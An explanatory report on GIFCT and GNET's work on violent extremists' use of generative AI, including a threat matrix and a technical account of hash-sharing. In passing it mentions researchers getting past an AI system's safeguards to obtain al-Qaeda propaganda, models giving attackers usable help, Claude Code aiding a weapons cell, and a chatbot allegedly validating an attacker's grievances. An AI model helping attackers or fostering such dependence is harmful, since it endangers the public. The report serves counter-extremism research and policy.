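# The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism and violent extremists' use of generative AI

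## What GIFCT is and how it came to work on generative AI

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit organisation in which technology companies work together against terrorist and violent extremist use of their services. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017. It runs a shared database for recognising known terrorist material, coordinates companies' responses when an attack has an online element, and funds an academic research network, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), at King's College London. Since 2023, GIFCT and GNET have also studied how violent extremists use generative AI and what platforms and AI companies can do about it.

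Generative AI means models that produce text, images, audio or video on request, such as a chatbot that drafts an essay or a program that reads a script aloud in a cloned voice. Synthetic content is material that such a model has made or substantially altered. It includes both a news bulletin with an invented presenter and a genuine speech that a model has translated and re-voiced. Most synthetic content has nothing to do with extremism. GIFCT is concerned with violent extremists, which it calls "TVE actors". These are terrorist groups, other groups that promote violence for a cause, and the supporters of either.

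### From four companies to an independent body

The founders' immediate problem in 2017 was that terrorist organisations such as ISIS were using social media, according to GIFCT's annual report for 2024. Propaganda that one company removed could reappear on another's service, and no company could see what the others had already found. In the early years, the founders ran the forum themselves and took turns chairing it.

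That arrangement changed after 15 March 2019, when an attacker live-streamed his assault on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. That September, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, led an event alongside the UN General Assembly. According to GIFCT's *About* page, the founding companies announced there that the forum would become an independent non-profit under US law, with its own technology, programme and operations teams. In June 2020 GIFCT (2020) named Nicholas Rasmussen as its first full-time executive director and announced the first members of an outside advisory committee. Naureen Chowdhury Fink is now the executive director.

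GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, up from 33 a year earlier, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. Seven companies joined that year: Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and a small company called 4D Hype. X, formerly Twitter, was the only member to leave, and GIFCT said it did so "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts". X was one of GIFCT's four founding members, and the other three remain.

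GIFCT counts five of its 39 members as offering AI services. Social media is the largest category, with 19. The category totals add up to 82, so many members fall under several, and a company counted under AI may well do most of its business in another category.

The membership has since grown, and GIFCT (2026) put it at 44 when it described its annual member forum in November 2026. Bluesky, Linktree and Spotify are probably among the newcomers, since their logos on GIFCT's *Membership* page date from 2026. That page shows separate logos for Meta, Facebook and Instagram, so the total is a count of platforms and overstates the number of independent companies. In the 2024 annual report, Ghayda Hassan, who chaired the advisory committee until 2025, hoped the membership would expand "beyond subsidiary platforms".

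Any technology company can apply to join GIFCT. It must publicly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity on its service, let users report content and appeal decisions, publish regular transparency reports, and commit to the UN's principles on business and human rights. GIFCT also asks applicants to show an interest in new technical tools and to give some support to civil society groups that work against extremism.

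### Who pays and who decides

The companies that founded GIFCT still hold most of the power in it. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube sit on its Operating Board, along with up to two companies that the wider membership elects each year. Discord and Twitch hold those seats for 2026, and Meta chairs the board, according to GIFCT's *Governance* page. The board sets the organisation's direction and provides its operating budget. GIFCT has begun to loosen this arrangement. It made membership dues compulsory in 2025 to spread the cost, and by November 2026 it was opening another elected seat.

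GIFCT's budget is modest for an organisation whose members together have more than five billion monthly users. In 2025 it took in $3.76 million and spent $3.24 million. It spent $1.23 million on support for members, about $392,000 on GNET, $347,000 on events and outside engagement, and $216,000 on the hash-sharing database and incident response combined. The working groups, which produced one of GIFCT's main documents on AI, cost $116,000 for that year's three themes.

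Outsiders advise GIFCT but do not make its decisions. The Independent Advisory Committee drew most of its members from civil society, a term GIFCT uses broadly to include researchers and technical experts, and the rest from governments and international bodies such as the European Union. Only governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, whose members have pledged to protect rights on the internet, could take part. GIFCT is now reshaping this body. In November 2026 it announced an Independent Advisory Council, whose model it describes as more flexible and expertise-driven.

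### The tools

GIFCT's best-known tool is its hash-sharing database. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and members use the shared hashes to recognise known terrorist images, videos and documents without exchanging the files themselves. When an item matches, each company checks it and decides under its own rules whether to remove it.

GIFCT uses the Incident Response Framework to alert members and share information during and after an attack. It treats Christchurch as the framework's prototype. The revised version, issued in September 2025, has three kinds of activation. A Perpetrator Content Incident concerns material that the attacker or an accomplice produced, typically a live stream. It requires a formal decision by the Operating Board and allows members to add hashes of the material to the database. If the attacker had a significant online presence but made no media as part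 of the attack, GIFCT can declare a Digital Footprint Incident and help members share information about that presence. An Incident Advisory is for events where the facts are still very unclear, or that have no obvious end, and GIFCT can convert it into another type as more becomes known. Members receive an intelligence bulletin afterwards.

During 2025, GIFCT and its members alerted one another to 113 incidents of offline violence. Fourteen met the criteria for activating the framework, out of 35 activations since 2019. Fink told members in November 2026 that the past year had brought a record number. Headlines in GIFCT's *News & Updates* and its earlier listings include nine Perpetrator Content Incidents between May and October 2026, in places as far apart as San Diego and Kuching, Malaysia. From 2019 to 2025, GIFCT opened hash-sharing for attackers' material only 13 times, and never more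 than four times in one year. The revised rules may explain part of the increase. Under both the old and new rules, however, the procedure starts from offline violence, so even a large volume of AI-made propaganda would not trigger it without an attack.

Working groups bring in people from outside the industry. GIFCT started them in 2020 and chooses new themes every year. Charley G., writing for GIFCT in *GIFCT's 2025 Working Groups Deliver Multistakeholder Outputs Progressing Safety Efforts Online* (2026), explained that the first groups met as a whole for an hour each month. They now meet less often, and GIFCT picks participants for each session based on the question being discussed. The 2025 groups had 178 participants from 40 countries. Of these, 38% came from technology companies, 23% from governments, and the rest from academia, advocacy and practical work against extremism. The recommendations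 in the groups' reports do not bind GIFCT or its members, and a company's membership does not mean it has agreed to them.

GNET is GIFCT's academic research arm, based in the Centre for Statecraft and National Security at King's College London. It mainly publishes Insights, short analyses that give their authors' views, not GNET's. In 2025 it published 120 of these, by 101 authors from 25 countries. It also briefs GIFCT's members, writes unpublished research for them, and alerts them to accounts and posts that appear to break their rules.

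GIFCT funds all this, so the companies whose platforms GNET studies indirectly help pay for it. The 2025 record is somewhat reassuring about GNET's independence. Sixty-five of that year's Insights described attempts by violent extremists to exploit the services of GIFCT members, and 18 members came up in these Insights. Still, it is easier to report that extremists abuse a platform than to criticize the company's response, and the figures do not distinguish between the two.

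### The work on AI, 2023 to 2026

GIFCT's work on generative AI began in the Red Team Working Group, for which Maggie Engler wrote a paper on the subject in September 2023. Red-teaming an AI model means testing it by trying to make it produce content it should refuse to produce.

AI featured more in GIFCT's plans for 2024 than in its publications that year. Courtney Gregoire of Microsoft, then chair of the Operating Board, wrote in the annual report that GIFCT had adopted a strategy centred on safety tools and guidance for evolving technologies, "in particular generative AI". But the year's working groups dealt with the hash-sharing database, incident response and gaming. GIFCT covered emerging technologies at one of three events it held with partners in New York alongside the opening of the UN General Assembly.

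In April 2025, Erin Saltman, GIFCT's senior director of membership and programmes, and Skip Gilmour, its director of trust and safety solutions, followed with a longer policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence: Threats, Opportunities, and Policy Frameworks for Countering VNSAs*. VNSAs are violent non-state actors, a category that includes terrorist groups. They drew on a dialogue with 40 participants and a review of 13 sets of rules or principles for governing AI. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, was GIFCT's partner on the project and supported it with a grant, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

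The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism co-hosted the launch on 29 April at the foundation's New York office (GIFCT, 2025). Officials from governments and several UN bodies attended, along with people from industry and civil society. Gilmour presented the findings, and GIFCT briefed the foundation's wider network in Berlin later that year.

A working group then took the brief as its starting point. GIFCT made AI one of its three themes for 2025 and asked the group to map how violent extremists were already using AI to recruit, radicalise and mobilise people, and to collect good practice and standards for AI safety products. The group's report, *Artificial Intelligence: Threats and Opportunities*, came out in December 2025. Its title is easy to confuse with that of the April brief, but two GIFCT staff members wrote the brief, while the report came out of discussions with companies, officials and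 outside specialists. GNET also published Insights on AI during 2025 and held a webinar on how extremists exploit the technology and how people who work to prevent extremism might use it.

On 18 February 2026, GIFCT presented the results of the 2025 groups in an online event and announced three themes for 2026, none of which is AI. One group brings together technical staff from member companies to look at ways of sharing warning signs other than hashes, such as web addresses and audio analysis. Another covers gaming and young people, and the third covers terrorist financing online. The themes change every year, so the absence of AI does not show that GIFCT considers the subject closed, and questions about it could come up in any of the three groups.

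GIFCT's public output nonetheless features AI less than it once did. AI does not appear in any of its news headlines from late April to 19 November 2026. Apart from incident notices, they cover topics such as file sharing, the overlap between terrorism and organised crime, and nihilistic violent extremism, which is violence with little or no ideology behind it that often grows out of online subcultures of very young people. GIFCT's second joint report with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, launched in June 2026, was about how terrorists turn armed conflicts in Afghanistan, the Sahel and Ukraine into online content.

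GIFCT now tends to discuss AI as part of other topics. At a briefing on terrorist financing during the UN's Counter-Terrorism Week, Nagham El Karhili, who works on GIFCT's memberships and programmes, mentioned the use of AI to automate small payments (GIFCT, 2026). At the member forum in November, GNET briefed companies on AI together with gaming and nihilistic violence. The December 2025 report appears to be GIFCT's latest public document devoted to AI. Members may have seen more, because since 2025 GIFCT has run Compass, a private portal for them with more than 160 guides, bulletins and other resources.

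## What GIFCT and GNET found about extremists' use of generative AI

Most of the extremist use of generative AI that GNET's contributors have documented is propaganda, much of it made by individual supporters on their own initiative. There is less evidence of uses that could do more harm. Researchers have catalogued hundreds of AI-made images, songs and videos, but they know of only a handful of attacks in which the perpetrator reportedly used AI, and they have not yet identified a recruiting chatbot run by a violent extremist group.

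### Propaganda, images and music

The best-known case followed the attack on the Crocus City Hall concert venue in Moscow on 22 March 2024, which Islamic State claimed. Within days, a user posted an AI-made news bulletin about it on Islamic State's server on Rocket.Chat, a messaging platform. *AI-Powered Jihadist News Broadcasts* (Borgonovo et al., 2024) counted five such videos from this user by 1 May. The user combined three kinds of tool: one generated a presenter, another read a script aloud in Arabic, and a third matched the presenter's lips to the audio.

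The videos' format was AI-generated, but their news came from official Islamic State bulletins. Some of the pictures were years old, and an item about Nigeria showed an operation in Mozambique. Other supporters liked the videos, and one asked for an English version. Another worried that a lifelike AI presenter was sinful, so the producer blurred its face. In August that year, New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ (2024) quoted Borgonovo, who thought a video of this kind was quite good for an AI product but "average" as propaganda.

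Similar presenters announced attacks in Bamiyan and Kandahar, Afghanistan, in May 2024. It is unclear who made these bulletins. *Automated Recruitment* (Minniti, 2025) attributes them to Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and says official channels distributed the Bamiyan video. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, by Broekaert and Clarke, attributes them to a supporter. If Minniti is right, the organisation itself had adopted the technology by then. But he attributes the earlier Moscow bulletin to ISKP in his text and to a supporter in his timeline.

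GIFCT's own publications also sometimes fail to distinguish official Islamic State media from supporters' work. In their April 2025 brief, Saltman and Gilmour wrote that better AI images were appearing across official Islamic State-affiliated publications, but they cited Borgonovo and his co-authors, who had described one supporter's unofficial videos. Broekaert and Clarke do think official Islamic State media have used AI for images and translation, though they say so cautiously.

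*AI or Aryan Ideals?* (Dean, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown of the far right's engagement with AI. Dean identified 38 public white supremacist Telegram channels that contained AI-related posts and downloaded everything they had posted from January 2018 to mid-April 2024. Keyword searches found 650 relevant posts, and a manual check of images, video and audio raised the total to 850. Because a single post could engage with AI in several ways, he coded 1,077 instances of engagement.

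In 447 of these, white supremacists used AI to make something. Half of this use was propaganda images, mostly hateful memes and heroic pictures of Nazi soldiers or mythical warriors. Audio and video made up 10%, including restored and translated speeches by Hitler. In another 15%, users manipulated a chatbot or image generator into giving an answer they could present as proof of anti-white bias or agreement with their own views. Disinformation accounted for 8%. Dean found only one exchange in which a chatbot gave advice on violence.

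Although the channels used AI, Dean found pessimism about it in 35% of all instances and optimism in 8%. The pessimistic posts warned of surveillance, liberal bias and control by a hidden elite. He explains this apparent contradiction by noting that white supremacists mainly fear what governments and technology companies will do with AI. Because he selected channels that contained AI posts, his percentages don't measure how common AI use is among white supremacists generally. His sample also ends in April 2024, and image and video models have improved for more than two years since then.

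The sources' clearest examples of users teaching one another involve music. *Melodies of Malice* (Lopes, 2024) studied the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan, where users had devoted thousands of posts to making propaganda songs with the AI music services Suno and Udio. They posted drafts, asked for feedback and used chatbots to write lyrics. They often set the same words to several genres, and made songs in languages including English, German, Portuguese, Arabic and Dutch. One song called on suicidal listeners to carry out attacks. Some users said they now listened only to songs they had generated themselves.

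Lopes cites press reports that AI songs "may have contributed" to the far-right riots in the UK in summer 2024, but he did not measure the songs' effect on listeners. Saltman and Gilmour, citing him, describe the music as "linked to" the riots, which leaves out most of the uncertainty.

### Translation

In *Considerations of the Impacts of Generative AI on Online Terrorism and Extremism*, Engler (2023) expected translation to be one of the big changes. Extremist groups had always struggled to find skilled translators, and she thought language models could virtually eliminate that barrier.

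*AI-powered Translation* (Bolpagni and Ristuccia, 2025) documented a video that a user shared on 6 May 2025 on the Rocket.Chat server where the Moscow bulletin had appeared. In the video, a narrator reads an editorial in Arabic from *An-Naba*, Islamic State's weekly newspaper. The Al-Battar Foundation, a media outlet that supports the group, had made the original, one of more than seventy such readings. The new version had English subtitles, which the producer had made with Whisper, according to the comment posted with it. Whisper is a free speech-recognition model from OpenAI that can transcribe Arabic speech and translate it into English. Bolpagni and Ristuccia could not identify the producer.

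The evidence that the translation was good is a reply from another supporter praising it. Bolpagni and Ristuccia do not report checking the subtitles against the Arabic, and they note that Whisper makes more mistakes on specialised subjects, which may well include an editorial full of religious vocabulary. The chat room had more than 10,800 users who could have seen the video, but this figure does not show how many did.

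One video is limited evidence of translation at scale, but Broekaert and Clarke also found supporters translating text with chatbots, often without acknowledging it. A competent translation is also harder for researchers to detect than an AI newsreader, so translation is probably more common than the published cases suggest.

### Recruitment

The gap between forecasts and documented cases is widest in recruitment. Minniti describes chatbots that talk to potential recruits around the clock and adapt to their vulnerabilities, but he does not identify an actual example. He documents only the news bulletins and online courses in AI for ISKP's propagandists. Millar (2026), in *AI and PCVE*, similarly writes that extremists can buy commercial data analytics to find people who seem isolated or frustrated. That is a plausible use of existing products, but Millar is describing what extremists could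 do.

Saltman and Gilmour give two examples of recruitment and radicalisation. In Indonesia, deepfakes appear to show the Bali bombers telling viewers to carry out attacks. These are real incitement, but they are propaganda for a general audience and do not converse with potential recruits. In the second example, researchers testing an AI system got around its safeguards and obtained a link to a store of al-Qaeda propaganda. The test exposed a weakness in the system but did not show extremists exploiting it.

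Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), found no studies showing that terrorists use AI to aim propaganda at susceptible people. They consider radicalising chatbots conceivable but unproven. Islamic State has used automated accounts on Telegram for years, according to Broekaert and Clarke, but many follow fixed rules and do not use AI. Broekaert and Clarke expect more capable versions in future.

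The closest thing to a movement's own chatbot is "Freemanbot", which Neves and Klein (2026) describe in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*. It offers legal advice and has been promoted by sovereign citizens, who reject the state's authority over them. It could feed users' sense of grievance when the advice fails in court, but it is marketed to people who already hold sovereign citizen beliefs.

### Attack planning

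Perpetrators reportedly used AI before three attacks in 2025: an explosion in Las Vegas in January, the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. GNET published two Insights on Pirkkala within two months. *AI at the Centre* (Baumgartner, 2025) recounts how a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls after emailing a manifesto to a newspaper. *Prompted to Harm* (Solea, 2025) reports the allegation that he wrote the manifesto with help from ChatGPT.

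It is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) examined the Las Vegas and Pirkkala cases and a New York case in which a man said he had "used AI" to help make a device. He concluded that AI did not appear, in any of the three cases, to provide a capability that would have been difficult to get elsewhere. He also thought it was unclear whether at least two of the cases were terrorism.

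GIFCT's AI Working Group lists the January 2025 New Orleans attack among incidents that reportedly involved AI in planning, citing a news article about the attacker's smart glasses. Wearing smart glasses is different from using a chatbot to plan an attack, so this case should not count as generative AI use without further evidence.

The public record is also incomplete because, as Broekaert and Clarke point out, authorities never discuss many foiled plots. They describe an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser whom Austrian police arrested in April 2025. Investigators found violent fantasies in his ChatGPT logs but no imminent plot. In such cases, a person is interested in violence and habitually uses a chatbot, but it is difficult to say whether either contributed to the other.

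### The threat matrix

In its December 2025 report, the working group sorted these concerns into nine threats. GIFCT then combined participants' views into scores for each threat's relative likelihood and impact. The scores were based on expert judgement, known uses of AI in completed and foiled attacks, and the group's discussions.

| Threat | Stage | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding information on weapons or tactics | Mobilisation | Several attacks and arrests, with AI's contribution uncertain |
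| 2. Planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Mobilisation | A US federal case alleging AI-assisted chemical research |
| 3. Help with attack planning and infrastructure for cyberattacks | Mobilisation | Reported use in planning; online discussion of cyberattacks |
| 4. Rehearsing attacks in virtual or augmented reality | Mobilisation | No specific case in the working group's report |
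| 5. Producing, refining and translating content | Radicalisation | Many documented cases |
| 6. Altering content to get past moderation | Radicalisation | Some documented cases |
| 7. AI-assisted distribution networks | Radicalisation | Mainly forecasts |
| 8. Chatbots and personas that draw people in | Radicalisation | Individuals' use of commercial chatbots; no known group-run recruiter |
| 9. Analysing audiences to find potential recruits | Recruitment | Forecasts |

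GIFCT calls threats 1 and 3 priorities. It considers attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons less likely but more harmful, and recruitment less prevalent than mobilisation or radicalisation.

A ranking like this can show a company what a varied group of specialists would look at first, which is useful to a small AI developer with no terrorism expert. The scores are relative and are not probabilities, so a company cannot use them to estimate how often anything happens. GIFCT's explanation does not cover how far participants disagreed. Some categories also overlap, so a person asking a chatbot about tactics could fall under both 1 and 3. Well-publicised cases probably influence the scores as well, since a bombing in which the attacker used ChatGPT makes international news and a subtitled editorial gets very little attention.

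GIFCT's ranking differs from Engler's 2023 paper, which was organised around propaganda, personalised recruitment, and malware and other technical abuse. Planning physical attacks, which was not one of Engler's categories, is now among GIFCT's priorities, and recruitment has moved down. The attacks of 2025 are the most likely reason for the change.

Engler's underlying argument has held up better than her choice of categories. "What is changed by generative AI is the economics", she wrote, meaning that extremists could do familiar things faster, more cheaply and better. The working group likewise says AI accelerates existing low-tech methods. But cheaper production matters only if production was what held extremists back. Glazzard and his co-authors argue that attention is scarcer than content, and that extremists now also compete with everyone else's AI-made material.

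Her 2023 view that AI was unlikely to let people without technical skills exploit security flaws is now out of date. Neves and Klein describe how a small group of relatively unskilled hackers used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records, a theft that became public in February 2026. The hackers were criminals rather than extremists, but extremists can use the same products.

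### The dispute over scale

Wells considers extremists' adoption of AI slow and largely experimental. His best evidence is that widely covered experiments, such as the AI newsreaders of 2024, did not become routine, and extremists still produce most of their material by older methods. He sees little sign that terrorist content has surged, that it has reached new audiences, or that AI-made propaganda is more appealing.

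To explain this, he compares extremists with organised criminals, who quickly took up AI for fraud, sexual deepfakes and cybercrime. The comparison makes him doubt that a lack of skill or money is holding extremists back, since many tools are free and easy to use. He also thinks content moderation is unlikely to be stopping AI-made propaganda while so much other propaganda gets through. Long-established criminal groups have adapted, so he doubts that being old and hierarchical prevents an organisation from doing so. The remaining explanations are ideological reservations and, above all, the possibility that AI has not helped extremists enough to make them change methods that already work.

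In 2023, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors terrorist use of the internet, reported early experiments by supporters of Islamic State, al-Qaeda and Hamas. An Insight from GNET (2024) documented 286 AI-made or AI-enhanced items from pro-Islamic State accounts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, found 102 AI-made music videos in a sample of 883 German far-right posts (*The use of generative AI by the German Far Right*, 2025). These collections cover different movements and used different methods, so they do not show a trend. The German far right also includes people who are not violent extremists.

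Proportions are more informative, and the available ones are low. Wells cites an analysis of UK far-right groups and personalities on X, in which about 2% of posts from January to May 2025 contained AI content. *Global Far-Right Extremist Exploitation of Artificial Intelligence and Alt-Tech*, a study by the Singaporean research school RSIS, reports that discussion of AI probably made up less than 1–2% of the content on channels in four English-speaking countries. Both figures are now old for such a fast-moving technology, and AI-written text could easily have gone unnoticed.

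Neves and Klein reply to the view that extremists' use is "experimental". They point to Telegram channels that teach jihadists about AI, Islamic State supporters seeking advice on models without safeguards, and sovereign citizens who share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. This is good evidence that users are becoming more organised, but it does not show how many users there are or what they achieved. Neves and Klein agree with Wells that extremists remain well behind cybercriminals.

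Broekaert and Clarke disagree with sceptics such as Wells mostly about the future. They argue that small gains in efficiency can add up, and that a few extra supporters may be enough for an attack. They write that AI can serve as a "force multiplier" for Islamic State's drones, media work and weapons, but they find little evidence that it has so far enlarged the group's audience or brought in recruits. They also found ISKP's official advice on AI naive. In its magazine, ISKP declared using AI a religious duty in June 2025, soon retracted that, and in one article recommended chatbots for business ideas such as a modest fashion line.

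Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, thinks counting extremists' use of AI misses part of the danger. He sees a chatbot as a setting where someone can radicalise without any contact with a group. The chatbot tends to agree with the user, who may grow attached to it. Each conversation builds on what the last one made normal, and the user comes to see the resulting beliefs as his own. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) also treats chatbots as a new environment for harm.

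Varga's main example is the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker killed eight people. Lawsuits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT had tracked her grievances over months and expressed empathy in ways that mimicked a human relationship. Varga accepts that the evidence does not prove a single causal pathway. By his own account, the attackers in several of his other cases mainly used AI as a source of information. He also has a commercial interest in the question, since his firm developed software that monitors people's conversations with AI.

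His argument deserves testing, but not with a list of attackers who used chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some attackers will too, whether or not the technology had any effect. Researchers would need to compare people who confided in a chatbot with similar people who did not, preferably before any violence occurred.

The evidence on propaganda and planning has the same problem. In April 2025, Saltman and Gilmour called for research comparing extremists' use of AI with similar activity carried out by other means, but little of the published work does this. Tell MAMA's *How AI-generated images fuel anti-Muslim, anti-migrant sentiment online*, for instance, describes a London School of Economics study of 622 far-right posts in which visual depictions of racist conspiracies received about 30% more amplification than other content. The study compared visual posts with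 the rest, so this result cannot show whether AI images spread more than ordinary ones. Wells also lacks a consistent measure of propaganda over time, so a moderate increase would be easy to miss.

In *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, Tech Against Terrorism put simple questions to 27 leading AI models and judged that around a third of the responses would give an attacker usable help. This is a serious finding about what is available to extremists, but it does not show how many of them ask such questions or what they do with the answers.

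The sceptical papers also predate what may be the most important case so far. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a weapons-development cell had misused its models. *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier*, an Insight that GNET published that November, connects the case to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, and to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It presents the case as a new route to missile proliferation. The Houthis hold territory and already had a weapons programme, so their experience is weak evidence of what a lone supporter could do with a chatbot. But if Claude Code did work for which the cell lacked the expertise, AI gave it a new capability, something the sceptics had not yet seen.

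## How hash-sharing works and where AI-generated content escapes it

Hash-sharing works best against material that people post repeatedly. Generative AI makes it easier to alter an old item or produce a new one, so its effect on GIFCT's database depends on how much an item can change before members' systems stop recognising it.

### From one platform to another

Suppose a moderator on platform A finds an Islamic State execution video. Platform A computes a hash of the file, checks that the video meets GIFCT's criteria for inclusion, and adds the hash to the database with labels describing the content. The video and the uploader's details stay with platform A. GIFCT can also create hashes, but it has no access to the original files its members hashed.

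Later, a user uploads a copy to platform B, which hashes the upload and compares the hash with the shared list. In the process GIFCT describes in its 2025 report, a human reviewer at platform B confirms the match before the company decides what to do. But GIFCT does not dictate how members use the hashes, so the amount of human review probably varies between companies.

The database's criteria depend heavily on who made the content. At first, it covered only images and videos from groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. GIFCT added attackers' own footage after the Christchurch attack. After a 2021 review, it extended the criteria to attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda publications, and web addresses where such material can be found.

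GIFCT lists 23 companies and services that use the database or are connecting to it. None of the seven companies that joined GIFCT in 2025, including TikTok and Anthropic, is on the list. GIFCT says the database's users are mainly services that host user-generated content.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

The database accepts two kinds of hash. An exact, or cryptographic, hash such as MD5 or SHA-256 identifies one particular file. It is quick to compute and almost never produces a false match, but any change to the file gives a completely different hash. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone compresses or resizes a picture. Thorley (2023), then GIFCT's director of technology, wrote in *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* that perceptual hashes catch more copies but are somewhat less precise and need more computing power. He listed PDQ and PhotoDNA for images, TMK for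 video, and TLSH for text inside PDFs.

PDQ is a good example because its design is public. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), the company, now Meta, released PDQ together with its video method and was already sharing hashes through GIFCT. PDQ shrinks an image to a small greyscale grid and applies a mathematical transform that separates broad patterns of light and dark from fine detail. It keeps 256 values describing the broad patterns, then creates a 256-bit hash by recording a 1 for each value above the median and a 0 for the rest.

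To compare two images, a platform counts the bits that differ between their hashes. With the usual setting, 31 or fewer differences out of 256 count as a match. In an idealised pair of unrelated images, each bit has an even chance of differing, so the hashes differ on average in 256 × ½ = 128 bits, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8. The threshold of 31 is about 12 standard deviations below that average, and the chance of an accidental match is about 1 in 10³⁷.

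Real images with different content can produce similar hashes if they share visual patterns, as two pages of black text on white or two stills with the same border and logo do. PDQ gives each image a quality score, which helps users discard hashes of nearly featureless pictures. A platform can choose a looser threshold to catch more altered copies, but it will get more false matches.

### Altered, new and personalised content

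Suppose the database holds the PDQ hash of a propaganda photograph, and a supporter uses an AI tool to sharpen the photograph and adjust its colours. If that changes 15 of the hash's 256 bits, the new version still matches. If the tool redraws much of the scene and changes 70 bits, the new version does not match, even though a person might recognise the original at once. These numbers are illustrative, but whether a perceptual hash still matches depends on how much the image changes visually, not on whether AI was used to change it.

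The subtitled *An-Naba* video discussed above is an example of light alteration. Subtitles cover only part of the frame, so a perceptual hash of the original could well match the new version if a member had added the original to the database. Replacing the narrator's voice would not affect a hash based only on the pictures.

Translation is a bigger problem for written propaganda. TLSH compares patterns of characters, and an English version of an Arabic manifesto shares almost none with the original. Audio content is also a gap in the database, as Thorley acknowledged, and image hashes cannot match the songs that 4chan users made.

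A wholly new synthetic item, such as the 2024 bulletin about the Moscow attack, cannot match anything until someone finds it and adds its hash. Members can then recognise copies of it, as they would with a filmed video. New propaganda has always escaped matching at first, but AI lets producers make new items faster, while moderators still have to find each one.

GIFCT still describes its criteria as covering content that a terrorist or violent extremist entity produced. The Moscow bulletin came from a supporter, and it is unclear whether such unofficial work qualifies. If it does not, a platform that finds the video can remove it under its own rules but cannot warn other members through the database. Because so much AI propaganda comes from supporters, such an exclusion could matter as much as the technical limits of hashing.

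Hashing would be least useful if a propagandist generated a different item for each recipient. Hashing one item would not help moderators find the next unless the two looked very similar. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, notes that matching suits known content that circulates repeatedly (CDT, 2021). Personalised propaganda at scale is still mostly a forecast, however, and a propagandist who made a unique item for each person would also lose the reach that comes from sharing.

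Terrorist content stays online mainly for reasons other than AI. *GIFCT Partners with UK Home Office on File Sharing Report* (Mellea and Charley G., 2026) found that such material remains available on file-sharing services despite hash matching and other measures. Islamist extremists post the same files on several services so that some copies survive. Much of this material is repeated, so hashing should catch it, but a hash only helps if a service checks uploads against it.

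### What the database contains

At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct items. Earlier figures are in GIFCT's *Transparency Report* (2021), *Transparency Report 2022* (2022) and report for 2024.

| Date | Hashes | Distinct items | Images | Videos | Texts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July 2021 | 2.3 million | 320,000 | 270,000 | 51,000 | – |
| December 2022 | 2.1 million | 370,000 | 280,000 | 90,000 | 200 |
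| End of 2024 | 2.3 million | 408,000 | 330,000 | 78,000 | 200 |
| End of 2025 | 2.4 million | 408,000 | 329,000 | 79,000 | 200 |

The database now holds nearly six hashes for every item. GIFCT counts a cluster of identical or nearly identical files as one item, so many of the hashes must represent variants. One file can also have more than one hash, because the database accepts several hashing algorithms. GIFCT's reports do not give the number of hashes due to each cause.

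The June 2022 attack in Udaipur, India, in which the attackers released a video of the killing, accounts for 119,764 hashes, about 5% of the database. The 2023 bank shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, which the attacker live-streamed, has three. These counts are a poor guide to an attack's severity because they depend on how many variants members found and which algorithms they used. The percentages in the 2022 report imply that Udaipur had about 216,000 hashes at the time. Members have since reviewed their entries and removed some they no longer considered necessary, which may explain the drop.

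The number of hashes grew by about 123,500 between 2024 and 2025, but the total number of items was 408,000 in both years. GIFCT does not explain why. Members may have added mostly new variants of items already in the database, or removals may have offset additions. The item counts are also approximate. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2023* put the total at about 390,000, but the increase reported for 2024 implies a 2023 total of 370,000.

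The database contains just 200 texts, although chatbots are best known for producing text. That number has not visibly changed since 2022, when GIFCT was planning to add branded publications, so the database is mainly a tool against images and video. Even a much larger collection of texts would do little against newly written propaganda, but it could help members recognise manifestos and magazines that people repost.

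### Terrorist content and AI-made content

A platform that bans terrorist propaganda has the same reason to remove it whether it was filmed or AI-generated. GIFCT's criteria follow this logic, covering the producer, the behaviour that the content shows or encourages, and any connection to an attack. Three-quarters of the behavioural labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. The rest are for graphic violence, recruitment or instruction, and imminent threats. Members can also add labels for an attack or an ideology.

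None of the labels GIFCT describes marks an item as synthetic. This makes sense for enforcement, because most AI-made content is harmless, and a member that removed everything an AI detector flagged would delete holiday pictures and advertisements while leaving real execution videos online. But without such a label, GIFCT cannot use its database to measure how much AI-made material members have found, which would be useful evidence in the dispute over scale. An optional label would not widen the criteria for inclusion in the database, although reviewers could apply it only when they had good evidence of how the item was made.

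Authenticity matters more after an attack. A convincing fake of an attacker's footage would not qualify for hash-sharing under the Incident Response Framework, even if it spread widely and frightened people. A member might still hash it by mistake in the first few hours. GIFCT (2025) says that concern about a possible rise in AI-generated content around attacks helped inform the framework's 2024 review.

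### What can supplement hashing

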